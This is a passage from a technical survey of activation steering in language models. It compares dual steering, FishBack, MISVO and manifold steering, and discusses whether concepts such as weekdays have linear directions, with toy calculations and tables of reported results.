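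The assumption about the probe may matter more in practice. Dual steering moves φ along β, including any part of β that does not belong to the concept. Suppose a probe in the three-token example has learned (1, −0.2) instead of (1, 0), perhaps because its training texts about women rarely led to the word "friend". Dual steering with this probe until "queen" has 90% of the pair's combined probability reduces the probability of "friend" from 0.2 to 0.073. This is still a large drop, though smaller than the drop to 0.032 under additive steering along (1, 0).

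Park and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it failed. Both mean differences separated the base contexts from the target contexts well, which is the usual test of a probe. But at the same probe reading, the steered vectors typically gave the target concept a lower probability than the vectors of ordinary texts did. The reading therefore does not determine the concept's probability, and a probe that is accurate on ordinary text can be inaccurate on steered vectors. Dual steering still preserved the off-target distribution better than additive steering in these tests. The first part of the theorem may help explain this, because it needs neither assumption. The exact dual path reaches each reading with the smallest total forward KL, regardless of the probe's quality.

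## The view that the effect must be measured from the layer that is steered

The theorems about steering directions, from counterfactual pairs to dual steering, hold only at the last layer. Researchers usually add steering vectors much earlier. In the studies of sentiment and detoxification that Lee and colleagues survey, probing and steering worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end.

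The middle layer is not always the best place to steer either. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of task, including arithmetic and capital cities, and found almost no effect at the middle layer and clear effects at layers near the end. The best depth seems to vary with the concept, so a measure of side effects that works at any layer would help.

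### Carrying the cost back through the later layers

FishBack, the method of Wang and colleagues, computes such a measure from derivatives. Let h be the model's vector at the layer we steer, and let f be all the layers after it, so that λ = f(h). The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of f. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th entry of λ changes with the j-th entry of h. A small change δh in h therefore changes λ by about Jδh.

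For a small change in λ, the KL divergence is about half of ΔλᵀHΔλ, where H is the covariance matrix Cov[γ | λ] from dual steering, also called the Fisher information matrix. Replacing Δλ with Jδh gives the cost of a change at the earlier layer:

D ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, where G = JᵀHJ

Wang and colleagues call G the pullback Fisher metric, because J pulls the cost at the output back to the layer being steered.

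The probe moves back in the same way. If β·λ reads the target concept at the last layer, then δh changes the reading by β·Jδh, which equals q·δh with q = Jᵀβ. The problem is now to find the cheapest δh that changes the reading by a set amount ρ. With a Lagrange multiplier ν for that condition, the function to minimise is

½ δhᵀGδh − ν(q·δh − ρ)

Setting its gradient with respect to δh to zero gives Gδh = νq, so δh = νG⁻¹q if G has an inverse. The condition q·δh = ρ then fixes ν, and the result is

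δh = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

with a cost of ρ² / (2qᵀG⁻¹q). As in dual steering, a program adds αI to the matrix before inverting it. Wang and colleagues set α to the median positive eigenvalue, which makes the result independent of the scale of the vectors, though not of every other choice of coordinates.

The three-token vocabulary from the discussion of dual steering illustrates the effect of the later layers. The tokens "king", "queen" and "friend" start with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and β = (1, 0) measures the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Suppose the remaining layers turn h = (a, b) into λ = (a, a + b). Then J = [[1, 0], [1, 1]], H = [[0.16, −0.04], [−0.04, 0.16]], G = [[0.24, 0.12], [0.12, 0.16]] and q = (1, 0). Each step in the table raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1.

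| Direction of the step | Step in h | Change in λ | Estimated cost in nats | P(friend) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.120 | 0.322 |
| H⁻¹q | (1, 0.25) | (1, 1.25) | 0.155 | 0.379 |
| G⁻¹q | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0.25) | 0.075 | 0.183 |

A step straight along q also raises "friend", because the later layers copy part of the step into the second coordinate of λ. The step in the second row uses the last layer's matrix H at the earlier layer without correcting for J, and it does worse than no correction. Only the step that uses G accounts for the copying, and it cancels most of it in advance. "Friend" still loses a little probability because the formula is exact only for very small steps, so FishBack takes many small steps and recalculates along the way.

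The best step changes λ by (1, 0.25), which is also the first step of dual steering. The two agree whenever J is invertible, because then JG⁻¹q = H⁻¹β. The best small step therefore changes the next-token probabilities in the same way at every layer, and by this measure steering at a middle layer has no advantage. Any advantage must come from something else, such as larger steps, a nearly singular J, or effects on later tokens.

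A changed vector in the middle of the network can affect every later token through attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. FishBack leaves out the effects on tokens after the next one, because G measures only the effect on the next token.

### How many directions matter

If G were a multiple of the identity matrix, G⁻¹q would point along q, and ordinary additive steering along q would be optimal. Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 entries, and found it very far from a multiple of the identity. Its effective rank, a count of the directions that account for most of G, had a median of 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the medians were between 3 and 6, but these came from an approximation that kept only 50 directions, which limits how high they could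 be.

The same result helps explain why cruder vectors often work tolerably well. Suppose a vector v gives the required change in the concept but differs from the best such vector by e. Wang and colleagues prove that v changes the next-token distribution by ½ eᵀGe nats more than the best vector does. For the first row of the table, e = (0, 0.75) and the difference is 0.045 nats (0.120 − 0.075). If G is close to zero in most directions, e can be long and still add almost nothing to the change. So a low cosine between a steering vector and the best direction is poor evidence that the vector is bad.

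### What FishBack counts as off-target

The formula minimises the total change in the next-token distribution, but steering is supposed to minimise only the off-target change. Unlike Park and colleagues, Wang and colleagues measure the off-target change on the neutral tokens alone. They drop all the words in the counterfactual pairs, rescale the probabilities of the neutral tokens to add up to 1, and take the KL divergence between the rescaled distributions before and after steering.

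This measure can't detect a change that multiplies the probabilities of all neutral tokens by the same factor. In the three-token vocabulary, "friend" is the only neutral token, so its rescaled probability is always 1 and the measure is always zero. Additive steering along (1, 0) at the last layer would get a perfect score, even though it cut the probability of "friend" from 0.2 to 0.032.

The appendix to *FishBack* gives the exact relation between the two measures. Let m₀ and m be the total probability of the pairs before and after steering. Then

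D(P^Z before ‖ P^Z after) = d(m₀ ‖ m) + m₀ D_pairs + (1 − m₀) D_neutral

Here d(m₀ ‖ m) is the divergence caused by probability moving between the set of pairs and the set of neutral tokens. D_pairs is the divergence caused by probability moving from one pair to another, such as from "king" and "queen" to "man" and "woman". D_neutral is the measure that Wang and colleagues report.

Their optimality theorem is about the left-hand side, and its assumptions and proof are essentially the same as those of the theorem for dual steering. To extend the theorem to D_neutral, they argue that D_neutral is the dominant term when the words in the pairs have little probability, and say that this holds throughout their tests. But they selected texts by the same rule as Park and colleagues, so the pairs started with a probability of at least 0.7, and the weight on D_neutral was at most 0.3.

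Minimising a sum also doesn't minimise each of its terms. Suppose one pair has a total probability of 0.90, and two neutral tokens, "friend" and "colleague", have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04. The table compares two possible results of steering.

| Result | Pair | "friend" | "colleague" | Off-target KL of Park and colleagues | FishBack's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neutral tokens swap places | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.081 |
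| The neutral tokens both double | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.037 | 0 |

The two measures rank the results in opposite orders, so the theorem doesn't predict the figures that Wang and colleagues report. Those figures have to be treated as experimental findings about how steering changes the neutral tokens' probabilities relative to one another.

### The tests on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B

The tests used three verb forms: third person ("run" to "runs"), progressive ("running") and past tense ("ran"). Wang and colleagues tested each concept on texts from a collection of web pages, using 50 texts for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B and 100 for Qwen3-8B. They steered each text to the points where the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pairs' total probability. They tuned the strength of every method separately and compared two methods only where both reached the same level on the same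 text, so a method could not seem to have few side effects just because it was weak.

The comparison used five existing methods. CAA adds the difference between the average vectors of two groups of texts, and ActAdd takes it from a single pair of texts. ITI, ReFT and Representation Surgery fit probes or simple transformations to examples. The "flat" version of FishBack steers along q without the correction from G. The last row of the table uses whichever of the five existing methods did best on each case.

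Each entry gives the median ratio of the rival's D_neutral to FishBack's, the range of the middle half of cases in brackets, and the share of cases in which FishBack did better. The columns for the two larger models leave out their deepest layers.

| Rival | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (0.81–3.03), 69% | 2.22 (0.88–5.66), 69% | 1.77 (0.94–5.19), 71% |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (2.32–30.89), 94% | 3.50 (1.63–10.98), 85% | 2.93 (1.38–8.47), 85% |
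| ITI | 2.01 (1.11–5.59), 80% | 3.08 (1.05–7.91), 78% | 3.61 (1.37–9.44), 88% |
| ReFT | 2.67 (1.36–8.52), 87% | 2.20 (0.89–5.60), 71% | 1.93 (0.94–5.87), 70% |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (1.16–4.99), 81% | 2.75 (1.06–7.07), 77% | 2.11 (1.00–5.72), 75% |
| Flat FishBack | 1.30 (1.03–1.82), 80% | 1.79 (0.90–5.13), 70% | 2.45 (1.38–4.84), 87% |
| Best rival for each case | 1.25 (0.75–2.63), 64% | 1.64 (0.75–4.35), 64% | 1.49 (0.89–4.29), 67% |

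FishBack's median is better in every row, but the spread is wide. CAA, the simplest of the strong rivals, did better than FishBack in about three cases out of ten. Choosing the best rival for each case is impractical because it requires running all five, so FishBack's narrow lead over that choice is a respectable result.

The comparison leaves out cases that one of the methods couldn't complete, so the ratios don't show that FishBack often reached more targets. At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, it reached 98% of the targets, compared with 56% for CAA and 29% for ActAdd. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, ActAdd reached only 13%, so its figures there come only from cases where it succeeded. But at layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, FishBack reached 91% and the flat version reached 100%.

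These tests used a modified version of the formula's direction, G⁻¹q, because Wang and colleagues worried that it might contain too little of q to reach the target in a reasonable number of steps. They mixed the part of G⁻¹q perpendicular to q with q itself in fixed proportions, so that the cosine between the mixture and q was 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models. But in the larger models, the median cosine between G⁻¹q and q was already between 0.68 and 0.87, so the mixture corrected more strongly than the formula does. In the toy model, where the formula's cosine is 0.8, a mixture with a cosine of 0.5 does worse than no correction (0.152 nats against 0.120). FishBack did better than its flat version, which suggests that the correction points in a useful direction, but this comparison doesn't test whether the formula gives the right amount of correction.

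The lead also disappeared in the deepest layers of the larger models. Each layer had up to 18 comparisons, from three concepts and six alternatives (the five rivals and the flat version). In Llama, FishBack was significantly better in 15 of 17 comparisons at layer 8, 10 of 18 at layer 16 and 1 of 18 at layer 24. In Qwen the counts were 15, 18 and 2 of 18. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a flatter G, since there is less to correct when its eigenvalues are closer together. In Qwen the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues fell from 120,000 to 18,000 and then to 2,900. But in Llama it was 4,000 at layer 16 and 3,900 at layer 24, so it hardly explains the drop from 10 comparisons to 1.

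A further test supports the view that J is needed. Wang and colleagues applied the last layer's matrix H directly at earlier layers, as in the second row of the toy table. On GPT-2 Small, this produced a median of 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target divergence as G did, and it was worse than no correction at three of the four layers. On Qwen3-8B, the medians were 1.41 to 3.56. Too few Llama cases reached all the targets to support a conclusion. The penalty for leaving out J tended to grow towards the output, where J should matter least, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

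### From one token to a whole passage

FishBack measures how steering an earlier layer changes the probabilities of the next token only. Entesari and colleagues steer at the last layer and measure the change over a whole response. Their method, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), adds a separate vector u_t to the context embedding at each position t and adjusts these vectors to raise a reward, such as a score from a model trained on human preferences.

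The KL divergence between steered and unsteered responses is a sum over positions:

D(steered ‖ unsteered) = Σ_t E[D(steered next token ‖ unsteered next token)]

The average at each position is over the beginnings that the steered model would write. This makes the sum awkward to minimise, because u_t changes both the probabilities of token t and which texts the later positions start from.

Suppose steering the second token produces a divergence of 0.5 nats after "queen" and 0.1 after "king". If steering raises the probability of "queen" as the first token from 0.2 to 0.4, with "king" taking the rest, the expected divergence at the second position rises from 0.18 to 0.26 nats, even though the steering vector there is unchanged. Entesari and colleagues call this second effect the suffix term. They leave it out because an exact estimate would require randomly sampling whole responses and could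 be very noisy. They also replace each token's divergence with the quadratic form ½ u_tᵀF_t u_t, where F_t is the matrix H averaged over texts that the unsteered model writes. They can estimate F_t once, from the first batch of responses, and reuse it.

They prove that these shortcuts matter little for small vectors. The gradient they keep is F_t u_t, which scales linearly with the vector. The suffix term they leave out is at most a constant times the summed squares of the lengths of the later vectors. Halving all the vectors therefore halves the gradient they keep and cuts the bound on the suffix term to a quarter. The bound on the full error includes sums over every other position and the square root of the vocabulary size, which is about 316 for 100,000 tokens. It therefore guarantees little for a long response with strong steering.

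Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on general prompts with four models and on programming problems with three of them. For each prompt, they generated 256 or 1,024 responses while adjusting the vectors and kept the one with the highest reward. They mainly compared MISVO with Best-of-N, which picks the best of the same number of unsteered responses, and AISP, another method that adjusts last-layer vectors. They report that MISVO had the highest mean reward in six of seven settings, including a tie with Best-of-N at 73.3% of tests passed for Llama-3-8B on programming. The largest gain on programming was from 70.3% to 73.9%, for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

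They also measured how far the steered model had moved, using 100 general prompts and that same small model. The KL column gives the divergence summed over each response, all of which the unsteered model wrote.

| Method | Reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – |
| Penalty on the KL divergence itself | 8.49 | 120.1 |
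| Penalty on the length of the vectors | 8.39 | 0.9 |

MISVO got more reward than unpenalised steering with less than a third of the divergence. The penalty on length kept the model very close to its original behaviour but produced less reward than Best-of-N. A weaker penalty might have produced more, so one row per method isn't enough to show which method has the best trade-off between reward and divergence. The measurement also doesn't directly test the suffix term, because it uses beginnings written by the unsteered model.

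More importantly for steering a concept, MISVO penalises all change. The penalty applies to raising "queen" at the expense of "king" even if every other probability stays the same, and it gives "friend" no special protection. When a reward favours only "queen", as in the earlier example with reverse KL, the smallest total change can still take most of the probability away from "friend". MISVO keeps a model near its usual behaviour while increasing the reward, but it does not guarantee that one concept will change while the others stay the same.

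MISVO's argument also depends on steering at the last layer, where u_t can affect later positions only through the token the model outputs. A vector added at a middle layer would also affect them through attention, so measuring its effect over a passage would require both J and further terms that neither method includes.

### Predicting where a steering vector will work

Billa asked whether a researcher can tell in advance which layer to steer, and whether steering will work at all. To answer this, Billa used the logit lens, an established technique that skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding step directly to a middle layer's vector. For each layer, Billa recorded how often the most likely token was the correct answer. For a second score, a small trained network adjusted the vector first.

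Billa sorts layers and concepts into three regimes:

- Both scores are low: the layer does not yet hold the concept, and no steering method can work.
- Only the score with the trained network is high: the concept is there but out of line with the output, so adding a difference of means fails and a nonlinear method might work.
- The plain logit lens scores well: adding a difference of means works.

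To test this, Billa built 24 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia", and tried them on five models. A family's highest logit-lens score correlated with the largest increase in the target's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero and barely respond. Among families that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models, with 9 to 14 families in each.

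Ordinary probes were much worse at predicting whether steering would work. In Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression classified the vectors with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. At the middle layer, steering raised the target's probability by 0.006 for arithmetic and by 0.000 for the other four tasks. At the layers with the best logit-lens scores, it raised the probability by between 0.157 and 0.386 for four of the tasks and by 0.003 for geography. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by contrast, steering against refusal already worked from the middle layer onwards. Together with the earlier findings on sentiment, this suggests that broad traits of a response may be steerable at earlier layers than the choice of a particular word.

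The first two regimes are stated too strongly. If we replaced all the vectors at an early layer with those from another text, the model would give that text's output, so a low score can't mean that no change at that layer would work. The second regime is also hard to reconcile with FishBack's results. At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, both FishBack and its flat version reached 98% of their targets by adding vectors, while CAA's difference of means reached 56%. Unlike CAA, they compute q = Jᵀβ for each text, which accounts for the effect of the later layers. The logit lens in effect assumes that J is the identity. A low score may therefore mean that the difference of means points the wrong way and that a suitable vector could still steer the concept. The comparison is indirect, because the two studies used different concepts and Billa did not test FishBack.

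To measure side effects, Billa applied each vector to 50 unrelated prompts and computed the KL divergence of the next-token distribution. This "collateral" KL is a third meaning of off-target. It includes every change on texts where the concept should be irrelevant, but does not measure changes to "friend" in the text that the researcher wanted to steer. The continent vector in Gemma-2-2B had a collateral KL of 0.059 nats and raised the target's probability by 0.198. For the mammal–bird vector, the figures were 0.010 nats and 0.132.

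Across 27 concepts in that model, the length of the vector predicted the collateral KL with a rank correlation of 0.96. This is compatible with FishBack's claim that length is a poor measure of collateral damage. Longer vectors tend to do more damage to a text they were not designed for, but FishBack chooses among vectors that have the same effect on the concept, and the direction of those vectors can greatly affect the damage.

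Billa also divides the rise in the target's probability by the collateral KL and calls the result efficiency. On this measure, the layers with the best logit-lens scores beat the middle layer for all five tasks. But for small vectors, the rise is proportional to the vector's strength and the KL is proportional to the square of the strength, so halving the strength roughly doubles the efficiency. The vector for odd and even numbers raised its target's probability by only 0.006, yet its efficiency of 3.4 was slightly higher than the continent vector's 3.3. Comparing vectors at the same change in the concept, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

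## The view that one fixed direction is too simple

Dual steering and FishBack both adapt the added vector to the text, but each starts from a single direction β for the concept at the output. Some researchers doubt that every concept has such a direction. Their evidence includes representations of the days of the week, which lie in a circle, and steering vectors that work on some texts but not others.

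### The strong and weak versions

Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, divides the hypothesis into a strong claim, that every feature a neural network uses corresponds to a linear direction, and a weak claim, that some features do.

A single feature that a network uses but that has no direction would refute the strong version. Refuting the weak version would require showing that no feature has a direction, and researchers have already found many features that probably have one. Smith considers the weak version well supported. Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis, because it is so hard to falsify and because a finding about one feature in one model provides little evidence about other features or models.

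Even the strong version is harder to refute than it sounds, because a failed search may only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99% accuracy at one layer. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but only the second was linear. Smith adds that people can usually rescue the hypothesis by making the definition of "feature" vaguer.

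Smith also argues that a network could encode knowledge without having a feature for it. A chess-playing network might always move its knights legally because of many small circuits, none of which contains a vector for the rule. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title should have said the strong hypothesis *is* wrong.

### Days and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known counterexample. To distinguish a feature that needs several dimensions from a bundle of simpler ones, the paper defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and two breeds of dog could be parts that never occur together. Points spread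 around a circle don't split in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and both coordinates are usually non-zero.

To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions and scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 for irreducibility. The groups for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order.

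Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model calculates with it.

For the intervention, they fitted a linear map from the model's vectors to a circle on which day d sits at (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7). In a prompt about Monday, for example, they replaced these two coordinates with Thursday's and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the logits of the answers almost as much as copying the layer's whole vector from a Thursday prompt, so the two coordinates were enough to represent the day. The test does not measure off-target change, and replacing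 the rest of the vector with its average could cause a lot of it.

### What "linear" has to mean

Engels and colleagues concede in a footnote that their circles are linear in one sense, since each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The circles are non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, acknowledges that the earlier definition conflated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features add and scale, so that a stronger feature gives a longer vector. Olah considers the second claim much more important, because most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions.

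A circle can satisfy this second claim, because each day has its own ray from the centre and a longer vector along the Wednesday ray means "Wednesday" more strongly. So the circle refutes a strong version of the hypothesis that requires one dimension per feature, but not a version that requires only adding and scaling.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) provides some evidence that separate rays describe weekday vectors better than a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day's vector towards the previous or next day, as if positions along the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times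 did.

Steering up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long push outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was undecided between two days, the vector mostly moved inwards along one day's ray instead of around the circle. At an even split, the vector was 21% to 27% shorter, which is consistent with length representing strength. However, days are discrete, and a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

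### Seven days under the output-based definition

Park and colleagues define directions for concepts with two values, so there are two ways to apply their definitions to the days of the week.

One option is to treat each pair of days as its own contrast. Monday⇒Tuesday, for example, covers the word pairs "Monday" and "Tuesday" in English and "lundi" and "mardi" in French. By their theorem on categories, if a model can produce every probability distribution over the seven days, the days form a simplex with seven corners, which needs six dimensions. A steering vector can then raise the probability of Tuesday relative to Monday without changing the odds among the other five days. In such a model, a circle of days can only be a two-dimensional view of a higher-dimensional shape.

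The other way is to treat "one day later" as a single concept with seven pairs, from Monday and Tuesday to Sunday and Monday. No model can represent this concept as a direction. Going once around the week brings us back to the start, so

[γ(Tue) − γ(Mon)] + [γ(Wed) − γ(Tue)] + … + [γ(Mon) − γ(Sun)] = 0

The definition requires each bracket to be a positive multiple of γ_W. Their sum, which is zero, would then also be a positive multiple of γ_W, so γ_W would have to be zero. The log-odds of each day against the one before it also always add up to zero, so no intervention of any kind can raise all seven at once.

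We can try this in a toy model. The seven days lie on a flat circle, with γ = (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7, 0) for day d, and a neutral token "the" has γ = (0, 0, 1). A text about day d has λ = (3 cos 2πd/7, 3 sin 2πd/7, 1). We define v as the λ for Tuesday minus the λ for Monday.

| Text | Vector added | P(day before) | P(day in the text) | P(day after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | none | 0.176 | 0.544 | 0.176 |
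| Monday | v | 0.014 | 0.176 | 0.544 |
| Friday | none | 0.176 | 0.544 | 0.176 |
| Friday | v | 0.620 | 0.251 | 0.011 |

The vector that moves Monday forward to Tuesday moves Friday back to Thursday, because the two steps are on opposite sides of the circle. Rotating λ by a seventh of a turn would move every day forward by one. A rotation is still a linear operation, λ → Rλ, but it amounts to adding (R − I)λ, which is a different vector for each day.

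The flat circle also limits which next-token probabilities the model can produce. To make Monday and Thursday equally likely, λ has to point midway between them or in the opposite direction. If it points midway, Tuesday and Wednesday are more likely than either, and if it points the opposite way, Saturday is more likely than both. A model that can make Monday and Thursday more likely than all other days must therefore use directions outside the plane.

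### Position stored in the length of a vector

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes a case that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small networks called gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat a random sequence of up to nine symbols, chosen from 30. A GRU reads one symbol at a time and keeps a single memory vector.

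The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared in the sequence, and recorded its position by the size of the vector, with larger vectors for earlier symbols. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest vector, receives it back as input and removes it from memory, which leaves the next symbol as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

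A two-symbol sequence shows how this differs from a linear code. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and encode each sequence as the first symbol's vector plus 0.1 times the second's. The sequences "bb", "ba", "ab" and "aa" become (0, 1.1), (0.1, 1), (1, 0.1) and (1.1, 0), which lie on one line in that order. The second symbol alternates along the line, so no linear probe can read it, and the representation is not linear by the measurement reading. It is linear by the intervention reading, because adding (0.1, −0.1) changes the second symbol from b to a whatever the first one is.

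Csordás and colleagues intervene in a similar way. To replace a symbol, they add the difference between two learned symbol vectors, with each entry scaled for the position. They compared this edit with swapping a linear subspace for each symbol or for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the accuracy of each method, averaged over five runs.

| Size of memory vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
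|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The onion edit also works in large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network lacks them. Both subspace methods failed in the two smallest networks, which is stronger evidence that those networks lack linear subspaces. The search method didn't cause this failure, because it found subspaces in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as input.

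This result counts against the strong version even in Olah's sense. The symbol vectors add, but a longer vector indicates an earlier position rather than more of the symbol. But the counterexample is limited to small GRUs on an artificial task, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for onion representations in transformers, the architecture used in current language models.

### Vectors that work on some texts and fail on others

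A more practical problem for steering is that one vector can have very different effects on different texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The steering method was CAA, which takes the difference of means between examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't.

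Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training differences pointed in similar directions, as measured by their cosine with the steering vector. It was also more reliable when the two groups of examples were further apart along that vector. The first finding makes sense because the steering vector is an average. If three differences are (1, 0) and a fourth is (−1, 0), their average is (0.5, 0), which pushes texts like the fourth the wrong way. The seven steps around the flat circle of weekdays are an extreme case because they average to zero.

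Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, but the differences might also point in different directions because a set of questions mixes several behaviours, each with its own direction. In that case, the concept would be badly defined, and the strong version of the hypothesis could still be true.

Braun also compared seven types of training prompt and found that they gave vectors with distinct directions but similar success. We should expect this if success depends only on the target, since many directions raise the target, though the vectors could still differ in their off-target effects.

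Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, offers a geometric explanation for unreliable steering. Each text has a central axis, along which the concept mainly changes, and a plane perpendicular to that axis. A push into some sectors of the plane, called sensitive, brings out the concept quickly, while a push into other sectors brings it out slowly. The axis predicts how strong the sideways push will be, but not which sectors are sensitive. The same steering vector can therefore land in a sensitive sector for one text but not for another.

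Gao reports this pattern for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. A stronger sideways push made the concept appear earlier, but the text also broke down earlier. Pushing along the axis alone gave the most stable output. The rate of corrupted text is a coarse measure of off-target change, because a fluent text that had switched from French to English would not count as corrupted. The hypothesis retains a linear element, the axis, but not the claim that one direction works for every text.

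Gao attributes the problem to having too many concepts for the available dimensions. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model has more than d independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap. This also limits how many concepts can meet the off-target condition exactly. But overlap alone can't explain why results vary between texts, because a fixed vector added at the final layer shifts each log-odds by the same amount in every text, whether or not concepts overlap.

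The variation must have another source, such as the starting probabilities. Adding 2 to the log-odds changes the preferred word if they start at −1, but not if they start at −6. When the vector is added at an earlier layer, the layers after it can also respond differently to the same vector. The hypothesis has so far been more useful for describing failures than for predicting them, because nobody can predict the sensitive sectors.

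### Steering along a curve

If the vectors for a concept lie on a curve, a researcher can steer along the curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. For each answer, they averaged the layer-28 vectors of all questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the model's vector with successive points on the curve and, for comparison, with points on the straight line between the same two averages.

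They judged each path by how far its outputs were from a second curve, which they fitted to the model's unsteered output distributions. They also tested whether distances between answers in the model's internal space matched distances along this second curve.

| Task | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | Correlation of distances, curved | Correlation of distances, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
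| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On the curved path, probability passed through the neighbouring answers in order. On the straight path it jumped between distant answers, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer. The toy week shows why, if we steer from Monday to Thursday:

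| Point on the path | P(Monday) | P(Tuesday) | P(Wednesday) | P(Thursday) | P("the") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.544 | 0.176 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.074 |
| Midpoint, straight | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.258 |
| Midpoint, curved | 0.053 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| End | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.176 | 0.544 | 0.074 |

The straight path passes near the centre of the circle, where no day has a large logit, so "the" gains probability even though its own logit never changes.

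The two paths end at the same point, so the curve helps only if someone wants to stop partway. By Park and colleagues' standard, if the target concept is Monday⇒Thursday, Tuesday is off-target and should keep its probability of 0.176, but the curved path raises it to 0.405. Wurgaft and colleagues have a different aim. They count passing through Tuesday as a success because it resembles the model's natural outputs, and they treat a direct jump from Monday to Thursday as a fault. By Park and colleagues' standard, that jump would be ideal if the other tokens kept their probabilities.

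Their most direct evidence about off-target change comes from a task in which the model learned a 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt. They fitted a surface to the vectors, and steering along one side of the grid left the position along the other side almost unchanged. They show this for example paths but don't give a figure for the change. Off-target change here means change in the other grid coordinate, not across the whole vocabulary.

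Manifold steering does not assume that a concept has one direction. But the curve for the days of the week still lies in a linear subspace, which Wurgaft and colleagues limited to 64 dimensions.

How smoothly the output changes along the curved path may also depend on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly between days. The transitions were smooth only when they steered near the output, perhaps because few layers remained to alter the result. They cite Sarfati and colleagues (2026) as another example of interventions that use curved geometry, in that case the geometry of a model's beliefs. Where a model's beliefs vary continuously, points between known states are more likely to be meaningful than points between Monday and Tuesday.

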